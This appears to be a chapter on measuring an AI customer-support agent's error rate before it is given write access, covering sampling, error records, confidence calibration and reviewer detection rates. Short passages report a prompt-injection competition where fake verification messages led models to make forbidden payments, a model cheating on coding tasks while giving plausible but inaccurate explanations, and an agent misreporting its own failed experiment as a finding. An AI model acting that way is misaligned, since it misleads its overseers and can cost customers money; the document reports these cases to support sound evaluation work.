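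About 2% of the shop's tickets concern product safety. A sample of 59 tickets would contain 1.2 of these on average, and has a 30% chance (0.98^59) of containing none. An agent that misfiled every safety ticket and nothing else would have an overall error rate of 2%, well within a 5% tolerance.

To rule out a 5% error rate on safety tickets, the shop needs to check 59 of them. They make up 2% of traffic, so finding 59 takes about 2,950 tickets (59/0.02), or about 3,600 to be 95% sure of finding enough. That many tickets arrive within two weeks, but staff who check a random 100 a week would see about two safety tickets a week and need more than six months to reach 59.

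The remedy is stratified sampling, in which staff divide the tickets by type and check a set number of each. Checking 59 tickets of each of ten types means reviewing 590, which takes about ten hours at a minute per ticket. The sample no longer reflects normal traffic, so staff have to weight the results by each type's share of traffic. For example, staff might find three errors in 59 safety tickets and none in 59 of the rest. If safety tickets are 2% of traffic, the overall error rate is 2% of 3/59, or about 0.1%, rather than the unweighted 3/118, or 2.5%. The shop should worry more about the 5% error rate on safety tickets than about the overall rate.

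Stratified sampling also depends on sorting the tickets correctly, and the shop can't rely on the agent's categories for that. The agent filed the ticket about the kettle that smells of burning under "delivery", so a reviewer who samples only the "product safety" pile will never see it. The shop needs another way to find such tickets, such as searching for words like "smoke" and "burning", or using a record of which customers later had a product recalled. Neither method will find all of them, so staff should also check a random sample from the other piles.

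### Promoting many categories at once

The shop might test 20 categories separately and let the agent act alone in each one that passes. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 5% in every category, exactly at the tolerance. Each test still has about a 5% chance of passing the agent anyway, so on average one category passes. The chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

To keep the chance of any such mistake at 5%, the shop can divide that 5% by 20 and test each category at 99.75% confidence. Each category then needs 117 clean tickets instead of 59, or 2,340 in all. The shop could reasonably reserve this stricter test for categories where an error is hard to undo, and accept that one of the harmless categories may pass when it shouldn't.

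The same arithmetic applies to a company that tests 20 agents, or 20 versions of one agent.

### When the agent or the work changes

Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, because the provider has updated its language model without notice. A change of model can also badly distort a test. When the registry in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* compared agents using a new skill with results from an older snapshot of the model, every testing method accepted at least 65% of useless skills, because the difference between the two models looked like a benefit of the skill.

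How much of its error record the shop can keep depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the shop can keep | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Old tickets and their correct answers | All of the agent's results |
| Edited prompt | Old tickets and their correct answers | All results, since a line about refunds can affect how the agent reads other tickets |
| New tool | Results for ticket types where the agent isn't given the tool | Results for every other type |
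| Same ticket types in new proportions | Results for each type, with new weights | Only types that had too few tickets |
| New product, language or ticket type | Results for the old types | The new type, from zero |

Small fixes need the same caution. After each error, someone will want to improve the prompt, and changing the prompt creates a new version of the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

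Checking that each version is better than the last isn't enough. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) simulated a series of updates to AI systems that analyse scientific studies and were supposed to keep their false-alarm rate below 5%. Requiring only that each update be an improvement let through a version above the limit in every run. Testing each update against the limit itself let none through, but also rejected some good updates. Each of these tests relied on hundreds of thousands of simulated studies, and a support desk can't produce data on that scale.

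The shop can still avoid starting from nothing by running the new version on old tickets for which staff have already established the correct category. This takes no further review, but it is a fair test only if nobody used those tickets to improve the agent.

It can also run both versions on new tickets and check only those where they disagree. The new version's error rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the share of tickets that only the new version gets wrong. Suppose the old version has an upper bound of 1%, and the two versions disagree on 30 of 2,000 new tickets. If staff check those 30 and find none that only the new version got wrong, the rule of three puts that share below 0.15%. The new version's bound is then 1.15%, after half an hour of review instead of five hours. Confidence drops to 90%, because either bound could be wrong. This works for categories and refund amounts,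 but not for summaries, which two versions will almost always word differently.

Changes in the work can be harder to notice than changes in the agent. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, stress that a landing system's measured reliability applies only to the range of winds and starting positions tested. The Toronto kidney model failed because of a file format that nobody had considered a test condition. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, list two relevant problems as unsolved for AI agents: calculating error bounds from interactions that aren't independent, and keeping guarantees valid as conditions drift.

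### Rare and severe errors

Some mistakes, such as telling a customer that a smoking kettle is safe to use, would be unacceptable even once a year. By the rule of three, staff could rule out an average of one such error a year only after checking every ticket for three years and finding none.

Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, which is about one failure in ten billion hours. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

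Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by considering what can be predicted from a period without failures. An observer with no useful prior knowledge should expect only an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. For the shop, with a uniform prior, the chance that n clean interactions will be followed by another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), just over a half. After a perfect week of 2,000 checked tickets, the chance of a second perfect week is about 50%, and the chance that the next ten weeks will all be perfect is about 9%.

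Finding and fixing errors doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones turn up first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a military-style command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the updated estimate, so each further improvement took proportionally more testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

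Besides observing a system, people trust it because its design is simple or because it differs little from one that has worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but think it strengthens the case only modestly. An observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours only if they already believed nearly that much. There is also no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so it is hard to say how much one program's good record should count for the next. A team that replaces its agent's language model has the same difficulty.

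The case for write access can rely more on limiting the damage an agent can do. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. For example, British nuclear guidelines of the time didn't let plants assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so plants had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms.

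If the shop's agent proposes a wrong refund 1% of the time and a separate check misses 1% of wrong refunds, only one refund in 10,000 will go wrong, provided the two fail independently. Both 1993 papers warn against assuming that. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a second language model might well misread the same rambling email that misled the first.

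A fixed rule that ignores the conversation is less exposed to this. In Uchibeke's competition, some attackers pasted in a fake message saying the bank had already verified the recipient. When the models had the full conversation and no check, seven of them accepted the message and made 111 forbidden payments. The message had no effect on the check, which compared the actual recipient with the approved list. However, such a rule doesn't test whether an approved recipient deserved the money, so the shop would still need its error record for refunds that go to approved customers without a valid reason.

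Limits can also extend what a clean record covers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages and an agent that has failed all ten tests at each stage. It calculates how many further attempts the agent could make, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt, before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the record covers 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, which the tests can't establish.

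The simplest limits don't depend on the agent's record. If the payment system refuses any refund above £50 and stops after 20 a day, the agent can't lose the shop more than £1,000 a day in refunds, whatever its error rate.

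## What an error record has to contain

An error record has to include the tickets the agent got right as well as the ones it got wrong. The shop's staff might keep a shared document called "Things the agent got wrong", with twelve entries after a month. Twelve errors is a 6% error rate if they checked 200 tickets and 0.3% if they checked 4,000. They can't tell which from the document, because nobody wrote down how many tickets were correct.

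*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for such records in hospitals. Software opens a record every time a person or another program starts using an AI model, so even a run that crashes leaves one. At the shop, a ticket on which the agent timed out also counts as an interaction, and leaving it out would make the agent look more reliable than it is. One of the paper's trials logged 2.9 million predictions about missed appointments, so a support desk with 2,000 tickets a week can log all of them and have staff judge a sample.

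### Choosing which tickets to judge

The shop should choose the sample by a rule that ignores how the agent did, such as a random 5% of each day's tickets, picked by software before anyone sees the output. Complaints can't replace this sample, because they can make the agent look worse or better than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on conversations in which users reported a factual error, and warns that error rates on these are expected to be much higher than in normal use. But a customer whose case the agent wrongly closed may just shop elsewhere, and that error never becomes a complaint. In shadow mode, customers never see the agent's output, so they can't complain about it.

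*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI agents, illustrates how large the distortion can be. AI models searched the business's archive for failures that someone or something had caught. They found 795 in the 764 conversations that contained correction-like language (104 per 100 conversations) and 1,118 in the other 3,302 (34 per 100). The rate for the whole archive was 47 per 100, so an estimate based only on the conversations found by keyword search would have been more than twice as high. Neither count includes failures that nobody caught at the time.

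Complaints are still worth keeping separately. OpenAI also checks whether a new model repeats specific mistakes that users reported, and the shop can do the same with each new version of its agent.

Sometimes a reviewer can't tell whether an output is right. If staff sample 300 tickets, find three errors and can't decide on nine, the sample's error rate is between 1% and 4%. Dropping the nine would give 1%, the most favourable reading. Refusals raise the same problem in tests of language models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept them in the results because a model that refuses the hardest questions would otherwise look better than it is.

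### One entry, field by field

Here is an entry for the blender ticket, in which the agent's summary left out the customer's last message.

| Field | Entry | What the field makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| How found | Random sample | Keeping complaints out of the error rate |
| Agent version | Version 7: model, prompt, settings and tools as of 2 March | Separating the results of different versions |
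| Request type | Refund after a replacement, 11 messages | Finding the types of ticket the agent handles badly |
| Source material | The thread and order record as the agent received them, 7 March, 10:42 | Telling an invention from bad data |
| Output | "Customer asked for a refund, then accepted a replacement, which arrived on Tuesday. Suggest closing the case." | Judging the ticket again if standards change |
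| Correct answer | Replacement arrived cracked, customer wants a refund, keep case open | Testing the next version on the same ticket |
| Error type | Omission | Choosing a fix |
| Severity | Moderate: costs the customer time, but the shop can reopen the case | Setting a separate limit for severe errors |
| Stated confidence | 96 out of 100 | Finding confident errors |
| Judged by, and when | Reviewer B, 9 March | Comparing reviewers and spotting changes in strictness |
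| Would it have caused a wrong action? | Yes, it would have closed an open case | Estimating the number of wrong writes |

Software can fill in about half of each record. For a correct ticket, the reviewer only has to confirm the request type and the answer, so logging correct tickets adds little work.

The "version" in an error record has to include the system prompt, templates, settings and guardrails as well as the name of the language model. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which adapts the meetings where hospital doctors review deaths and complications, lists these four items among the details an investigator needs. It also has investigators consider whether existing monitoring should have detected the failure and, if so, why it didn't.

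An error record has to contain the source material the agent had when it made the error, because someone may correct the order record before the error is reviewed. Teams may be most tempted to skip this field, since they can always look up the ticket later. *Understand Why an Agent Can Be Confidently Wrong*, a training page from Salesforce, which sells customer service agents, describes a fictional retailer whose agent invents a loyalty membership for one customer and cites the wrong order for another. The membership is a hallucination, but the wrong order comes from duplicate customer records, which no change to the prompt would fix. A reviewer can only tell the two errors apart by looking at the source material the agent had.

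Noori and colleagues found a less obvious case in an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model predicts circulatory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of the latest laboratory results rose from under two hours to over 22. A doctor could have mistaken the falling score for improvement. The researchers could see the cause because the log recorded the inputs with each prediction.

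The date of the judgement matters because graders change. When staff at the calligraphy business ran the same prompt for finding failures weeks apart, its sensitivity differed by 30–50%. If the shop uses an AI grader, an apparent improvement in March may be due to a change in the grader. The errors that people and AI graders miss are a larger problem, and staff can't measure how many there are without knowing who judged what.

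The field on wrong actions records whether each error would have led to a wrong write, which is the risk the shop would take by granting write access. If staff find twelve errors in 300 tickets and three would have led to a wrong write, the observed rate of wrong writes is 1%, with an upper bound of about 2.6%. The reviewer should judge the proposed action separately from the summary, since the agent can summarize a ticket correctly and still propose the wrong action.

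The field on how staff found an error is there to prevent a mistake that the calligraphy business made and later corrected in public. The business had reported that its written rules for agents caught none of 19 cases of repeated work, while automatic checks caught five and a person caught 14. But it had found the 19 cases by searching for the person's corrections. When a written rule works, there is nothing to correct, so the search could not have found any cases where a rule had worked.

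### Hallucinations: per statement and per output

A summary usually contains several statements, so the shop can measure either the share of statements that are hallucinations or the share of outputs that contain at least one. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, reports both. The two figures can differ widely. If each statement independently has a 1% chance of being a hallucination, an output with 20 statements has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of containing at least one.

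Statements in the same output often aren't independent. Suppose 100 summaries contain 2,000 statements, 20 of them hallucinations. The per-statement rate is 1%, but the share of summaries affected could be anywhere from 1%, if one summary contains all 20 hallucinations, to 20%, if each is in a different summary. The shop can't calculate one rate from the other, so it has to record both.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of agents on financial research tasks, shows both effects. It counts claims that are hallucinated or unverifiable. For the model Kimi K3, these made up 3.6% to 4.6% of claims regardless of response length, but the share of responses with at least one such claim rose from 43% in the quarter of responses with the fewest claims to 81% in the quarter with the most. Hallucinated or unverifiable claims were also concentrated in a minority of questions. Across 18 set-ups, the worst-affected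 tenth of questions contained 38% to 93% of these claims.

An agent's error rate per statement can improve while its error rate per output hardly changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged, the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because each response made more claims. The per-output rate matters more for promotion, since one false statement is enough to cause a wrong refund. The per-statement rate helps show whether a new version is more accurate or just writes less.

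Reviewers need a rule for splitting outputs into statements. "Bought in March, receipt attached, under warranty" contains three statements, and the customer's message supports none of them. Reviewers should also note whether the source contradicts a statement or just fails to support it. The legal study reports a strict rate that counts only contradictions. By that standard, "receipt attached" is an error because the ticket has no attachment, but "bought in March" isn't, because the customer never gave a date. Reviewers can agree on the strict rate more easily, but it leaves out invented details that nobody can disprove, and an invented purchase date could decide a warranty claim.

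A more detailed list of error types can help with repairs. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses an AI grader to sort errors in financial summaries into ten kinds, including facts attached to the wrong person or company, wrong numbers, dropped negations, events in the wrong order and invented causes. The shop probably needs only the four or five it sees often.

### Misclassifications: a table of categories

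Staff should record each ticket's correct category, not just whether the agent's was wrong. They can then draw up a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each one the agent assigned. The one below is for 1,000 invented tickets.

| True category | Filed as delivery | Filed as returns | Filed as repairs | Filed as product safety | Share filed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
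| Delivery (450) | 440 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 98% |
| Returns (330) | 8 | 318 | 4 | 0 | 96% |
| Repairs (200) | 3 | 5 | 192 | 0 | 96% |
| Product safety (20) | 9 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The agent files 950 of the 1,000 tickets correctly, so its accuracy is 95%, but it has never recognised a safety ticket. Nobody on the safety team would notice, because they would assume that no safety tickets had come in. The average of the four rows is 73%, which is low enough to suggest a problem, but the shop is better off reading the rows themselves. It can then set a tolerance for each cell. For example, it might accept one delivery ticket in 20 going to returns, but hardly any safety tickets going to delivery.

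This happened to a rare group in one of the MedLog trials, where a New York hospital system used a model to predict which patients would miss appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 59%. Noori and colleagues think the model was fitted to daytime patients, because 42% of evening appointments were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of predictions, so the error barely affected the overall figures. The researchers found it because the records let them sort predictions by time of day and department.

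### Omissions: starting from the source

Checking the statements in the blender summary can't catch the omission, because missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). A log of false statements therefore never contains an omission, however long the trial runs.

A check for omissions has to start from the source. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in hospital summaries, separately assesses whether a sentence in the patient's notes belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. A sentence that belongs but isn't covered is an omission. The method estimates what belongs by learning from summaries that clinicians have written.

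The shop's reviewers can do a simple version by hand. Before opening the agent's summary, the reviewer reads the thread and lists what the next colleague needs to know. For the blender, the list is the refund request, the agreed replacement, its arrival, the crack and the renewed request for money. The summary covers three of these five facts. The shop can then report the share of needed facts that the agent left out and the share of outputs that lack at least one. This takes longer than checking the agent's sentences, so the estimate of one minute per ticket is too low for long threads.

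The extra time is probably worth it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tested AI models on medical consultations, found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most were omissions, where the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. Support tickets differ from medical consultations, but the example of the kettle that smells of burning shows how similar omissions could happen in a shop.

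### Measuring "confidently wrong"

To count confidently wrong summaries, the shop needs a definition that two reviewers would apply the same way. It can have the agent rate its confidence in each summary from 0 to 100, and count a summary as confidently wrong if the agent rated it 90 or higher and it is wrong on a point that would change what staff do. The shop should set the threshold before the trial.

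The shop can then divide its count of wrong outputs with confidence of at least 90 by three totals. Dividing by all outputs shows how often staff will meet such an error. Dividing by all wrong outputs shows how often the agent is highly confident when it is wrong. If the shop plans to let the agent act alone whenever its confidence is at least 90, it should divide by the number of outputs at or above 90, because that gives the error rate of the actions nobody would check.

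Stated confidence is useful only if accuracy rises with it, which staff can test by grouping outputs into confidence bands and comparing the accuracy of each band. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) did this for agents that answered questions from a folder of financial documents. Sánchez works at the company Toryx and argues for checking evidence instead of trusting confidence. These are the results for an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model when the folder held only relevant documents.

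| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: correct | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 1 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 60–79 | 5 | 80% | 0 | – |
| 80–89 | 20 | 65% | 0 | – |
| 90–100 | 97 | 95% | 123 | 83% |

In Fable 5's top confidence band, average confidence roughly matched accuracy, at 94.5 and 95% respectively. GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, but got 17% of them wrong, so a rule that let it act alone above 90 would not screen out any of its errors. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy in the top band fell to 89%, while its average confidence there dropped by only one point. A team that checks confidence on short tickets may therefore be misled about long ones.

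These figures are rough because each model answered the same 41 questions three times, which gives fewer than 123 independent answers, and because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format. Across six models, with the irrelevant documents included, 72% of wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

Other research suggests that the value of stated confidence depends heavily on the model and the task. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)^2, where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.25 at 50%. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and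 five models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was clearly more confident when it was right.

Confidence estimates are less reliable on harder or more unusual tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It estimated a 62% chance of success on average and settled 10% of them. Some of that gap comes from selection, because choosing the problems it rated highest favors those it overestimated. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed the age of a text's author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the guess was wrong. Neither task is much like sorting tickets,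 so the shop will have to measure how well its own agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

A sample of 200 is small for this. Suppose the agent gives 40 of the 200 tickets a confidence of 95 or more and gets 39 of them right. The observed error rate in that band is 2.5%, but the upper bound is about 11%. To rule out a 1% error rate, the shop would need 299 tickets in the band without an error. Since only one ticket in five falls in the band, it would have to judge about 1,500 tickets to get that many. If the agent put nearly every ticket in the top band, the shop would need to judge fewer, but the confidence scores wouldn't help separate good outputs from bad ones.

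### Severity

An error record can use one of several published severity scales. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization scale (none, mild, moderate, severe, death) to rate the harm that wrong medical advice could do. Rating potential harm also suits a read-only trial, where an error hasn't yet harmed anyone. When two clinicians disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe rating. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 is an imprecision that preserves the gist and 4 is a confident fabrication.

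Wang's scale measures how wrong a statement is, and the World Health Organization's measures what the error could do to someone. The harm matters more for write access, because one wrong digit in an account number is a small slip but can send a refund to a stranger. Three levels could be enough for the shop: minor errors waste staff time, moderate ones make a customer lose time or money that the shop can restore, and severe ones risk injury or a loss that nobody can reverse.

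If the levels are combined into one weighted score, an agent that makes a severe error can score better than one that makes only minor errors. Suppose a minor error counts for 1 point, a moderate one for 3 and a severe one for 10. In 300 tickets, one agent makes 30 minor errors, for 30 points. Another makes ten minor errors and tells one customer that a smoking kettle is safe to use, for a better score of 20 points. Raising the weight for severe errors to 1,000 would fix this case, but the score would then be little more than a count of severe errors, which the shop could keep directly.

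A separate limit for severe errors is simpler. *First, do NOHARM* reports the share of cases with potentially severe harm alongside a severity-weighted score. OpenAI also separates misbehaviour by its coding agents into severity levels. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than its predecessor, but nearly all of it was low severity. The rate at level 3 out of 4 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4.

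The shop could require that 299 judged tickets contain no severe errors and at most eight errors of any kind. The first requirement rules out a severe error rate of 1% or more, and the second rules out an overall error rate of 5% or more. Because the agent has to meet both, an agent whose true error rate reaches either level has at most about a 5% chance of promotion.

The shop has to include enough long and awkward tickets in its sample to count their severe errors directly, because it can't reliably estimate severe errors from mild ones. Wang scored 21 openly available models on 10,000 questions each. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% wrong, but in the upper part of the severity scale, the number of errors fell about 4.5-fold with each extra point for DeepSeek and 13-fold for Ministral. Wang also used each model's errors on easy questions to predict its severe errors on hard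 ones, and the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

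## How many errors reviewers and AI graders miss

A reviewer at the shop checks 200 tickets and finds four errors, which looks like an error rate of 2%. But if the reviewer notices only 60% of errors, the tickets probably contain six or seven, and the agent's error rate is about 3.3%. The share of real errors that a reviewer finds is called the detection rate. An error record depends on this rate as much as on the agent, so a short list of errors may only mean that the reviewer was in a hurry.

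### From errors found to errors made

If the agent's true error rate is p, and the reviewer catches a fraction d of errors and never marks a correct ticket as wrong, then the share of tickets marked wrong is p × d. Dividing that share by d gives the true error rate. For example, if the reviewer catches 60% of errors and marks 2% of tickets wrong, the true error rate is 2% / 0.6 = 3.3%.

Missed errors also lengthen the clean run the shop needs. An agent with error rate ε breaks the run only when it makes an error and the reviewer notices, which happens on a share εd of tickets. The shop therefore needs the smallest N for which (1 − εd)^N is at most δ.

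| Detection rate | Clean run, 5% tolerance | Clean run, 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 |
| 90% | 66 | 332 |
| 80% | 74 | 373 |
| 60% | 99 | 498 |
| 40% | 149 | 748 |
| 20% | 299 | 1,497 |

A shop that stopped after 59 tickets with no errors found, using a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, would have ruled out only error rates above about 8%. A reviewer who never opens the threads will catch almost no omissions, and if the detection rate is zero, no number of tickets is enough to rule out any omission rate.

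A single detection rate can hide differences in how often reviewers catch each kind of error. Suppose the reviewer finds 90% of misfiled tickets but only 30% of omissions, and the record contains three misfiled tickets and one omission. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives about 3.3 errors of each kind. The total is the same as before, but the record makes misfiling look like the agent's main weakness when the agent leaves things out just as often.

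Reviewers also mark some correct tickets as wrong. If they do this to a share f of the correct tickets, the share of all tickets marked wrong is

o = p × d + (1 − p) × f, which gives p = (o − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With d at 60% and f at 1%, four marked tickets in 200 give an estimated true error rate of 1.7%, about half the earlier figure. With f at 2%, the estimate is zero, because a reviewer who wrongly marks one correct ticket in 50 would mark four in 200 even if the agent made no errors. The marks become less informative about the agent's error rate as f gets closer to d.

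With human reviewers, the shop can usually avoid this correction, because a second look at the four marked tickets takes a few minutes and removes most false alarms. Missed errors are much harder to find, since they could be anywhere among the other 196 tickets.

### Reviewers who stop checking

Detection rates tend to fall as people get used to a system that is mostly right. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this in Claude Code, its programming agent, which used to ask users for permission at each step. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and they paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the 93% doesn't measure how many errors users missed. Anthropic also has a product to promote, a mode that approves safer actions automatically. Still, the shop's staff would be in much the same position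 after approving a few hundred good suggestions.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes widening an agent's powers when people correct its output less often than they used to, and rarely enough in absolute terms. Weber and Taneja, the two Pheo employees who criticised the rule of ten clean approvals, acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

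The recorded error rate can also fall because the reviewer catches fewer errors. Suppose the agent gets 5% of tickets wrong every month from January through April. In January the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so the recorded rate is 4%. By April the reviewer catches 40%, and the recorded rate is 2%. If write access requires a falling rate that is no higher than 3%, the agent now qualifies without having improved. Weber and Taneja propose monitoring the reviewers too, by periodically giving them cases with known errors.

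Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on how people supervise automated systems found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate it. The shop therefore shouldn't expect to solve the problem by choosing experienced staff or reminding them to be careful, particularly if they review tickets between phone calls.

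Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors as the agent improves, because errors become rarer. At one minute per ticket, someone reviewing an agent with a 5% error rate encounters an error every 20 minutes on average. At a 1% error rate, the average is an hour and 40 minutes. Detection may therefore be lowest when the shop is trying to establish a strict limit on the error rate, which is also when missed errors matter most.

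Changing the review task should reduce missed errors more than urging reviewers to concentrate. If reviewers have to choose a category before seeing the agent's choice, they can't simply agree with it, and this adds only seconds for most tickets. The shop can also log how long each review takes. If someone approves the summary of an eleven-message thread after six seconds, the shop should treat that ticket as unreviewed.

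Reviewers can also be too quick to believe an agent's account of its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes testing how often Anthropic's model cheated on programming tasks. An automatic grader marked some of its attempts as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader had bugs, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On a closer reading, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference mattered. This is one person's experience, from research peralice calls tentative, but a reviewer who starts with the agent's explanation could easily dismiss a correct warning.

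### When two reviewers disagree

The shop can have two people judge the same 200 tickets separately to see how much its record depends on who does the judging. Suppose Reviewer A marks six tickets as wrong, Reviewer B marks five, and three are on both lists. The reviewers agree on those three and on the 192 that neither marked, or 97.5% of the tickets.

That sounds better than it is. When errors are rare, two people who marked tickets at random would also agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

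κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.025 + 0.97 × 0.975, or 94.7%, and kappa is only 0.53.

The two lists can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Once the reviewers have confirmed that all eight marked tickets are wrong, they can check how many of B's five errors A also found. A found three, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the errors, then A's six imply a total of ten, and both reviewers missed two. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times.

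The method assumes that A and B find errors independently. In practice, both will find the obvious errors and both may miss one in the last line of a long thread, so the estimate of ten is more likely to be too low than too high. It is also very rough, since it would have been 15 if two tickets had been on both lists instead of three.

The two reviewers should look at the source material together before deciding whether the five tickets that only one of them marked are errors. Often one reviewer missed something, and the ticket counts as an error. In other cases both saw the same thing but applied different rules. One may count every unsupported statement as an error, while the other counts only contradictions. The shop then has to settle the rule, write it down and rejudge the earlier tickets it affects. If the reviewers still can't agree, someone responsible for the work, such as the head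 of refunds, can decide. Until then, it is safer to count the ticket as an error.

Staff should keep each reviewer's original verdict as well as the agreed one. If the record contains only agreed verdicts, the reviewers appear to agree on everything, and nobody can estimate how many errors they missed.

Having two people judge every ticket shortens a trial but takes more reviews. If each reviewer independently finds 60% of errors, together they find 84% (1 − 0.4^2). The clean run needed for a 5% tolerance then falls from 99 tickets to 70, but the number of reviews rises from 99 to 140. A second reviewer is more useful on a small share of the tickets, to measure the first reviewer's detection rate.

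### What an AI grader's agreement rate means

A shop without enough staff to review an agent's output may use a language model to grade it. The usual evidence for such a grader is that it agrees with people. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) studied whether agents still choose a suitable tool when other people publish misleading ones. Their grader used fixed matching rules and a language model to judge each choice, and it agreed with human judgement on 93.0% of 200 audited outcomes, with a kappa of 0.86.

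Those two figures imply that chance agreement was about 50%, which fits an audit in which roughly half the outcomes were failures. Far fewer of the shop's tickets are failures. Suppose a grader misjudges 7% of good tickets and 7% of bad ones, and the agent makes errors in 40 of the week's 2,000 tickets. The grader would catch 37 of the 40, but it would also mark 137 correct tickets as wrong, so only about a fifth of the tickets it marked as wrong would contain errors. Its agreement with people would still be 93%, but kappa would fall to about 0.3, and the shop would record an error rate of 8.7% for an agent whose true rate is 2%.

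Yeon and colleagues also checked how much the grader's mistakes affected their results. They put 95% upper bounds of about 0.20 on the chance that an agent kept choosing suitable tools under the two hardest conditions. When they counted the grader's wrong passes as failures, those bounds changed by at most 0.05. Their conclusion that the agents did badly still holds after a change of 0.05, but the same change would be too large for an organization trying to show that its agent's error rate is below 5%, because it equals the entire error rate allowed.

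An AI grader's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Researchers have found that language models tend to rate their own output above equally good work from elsewhere. If the shop asks a model to compare its own summaries with ones the staff wrote, the model may well favour its own. Using a different company's model as the grader should reduce this bias.

Models can also overlook faults in their own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It capped their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra had all the information it needed to spot this mistake, so asking an agent to check its own work is a weak substitute for a separate review.

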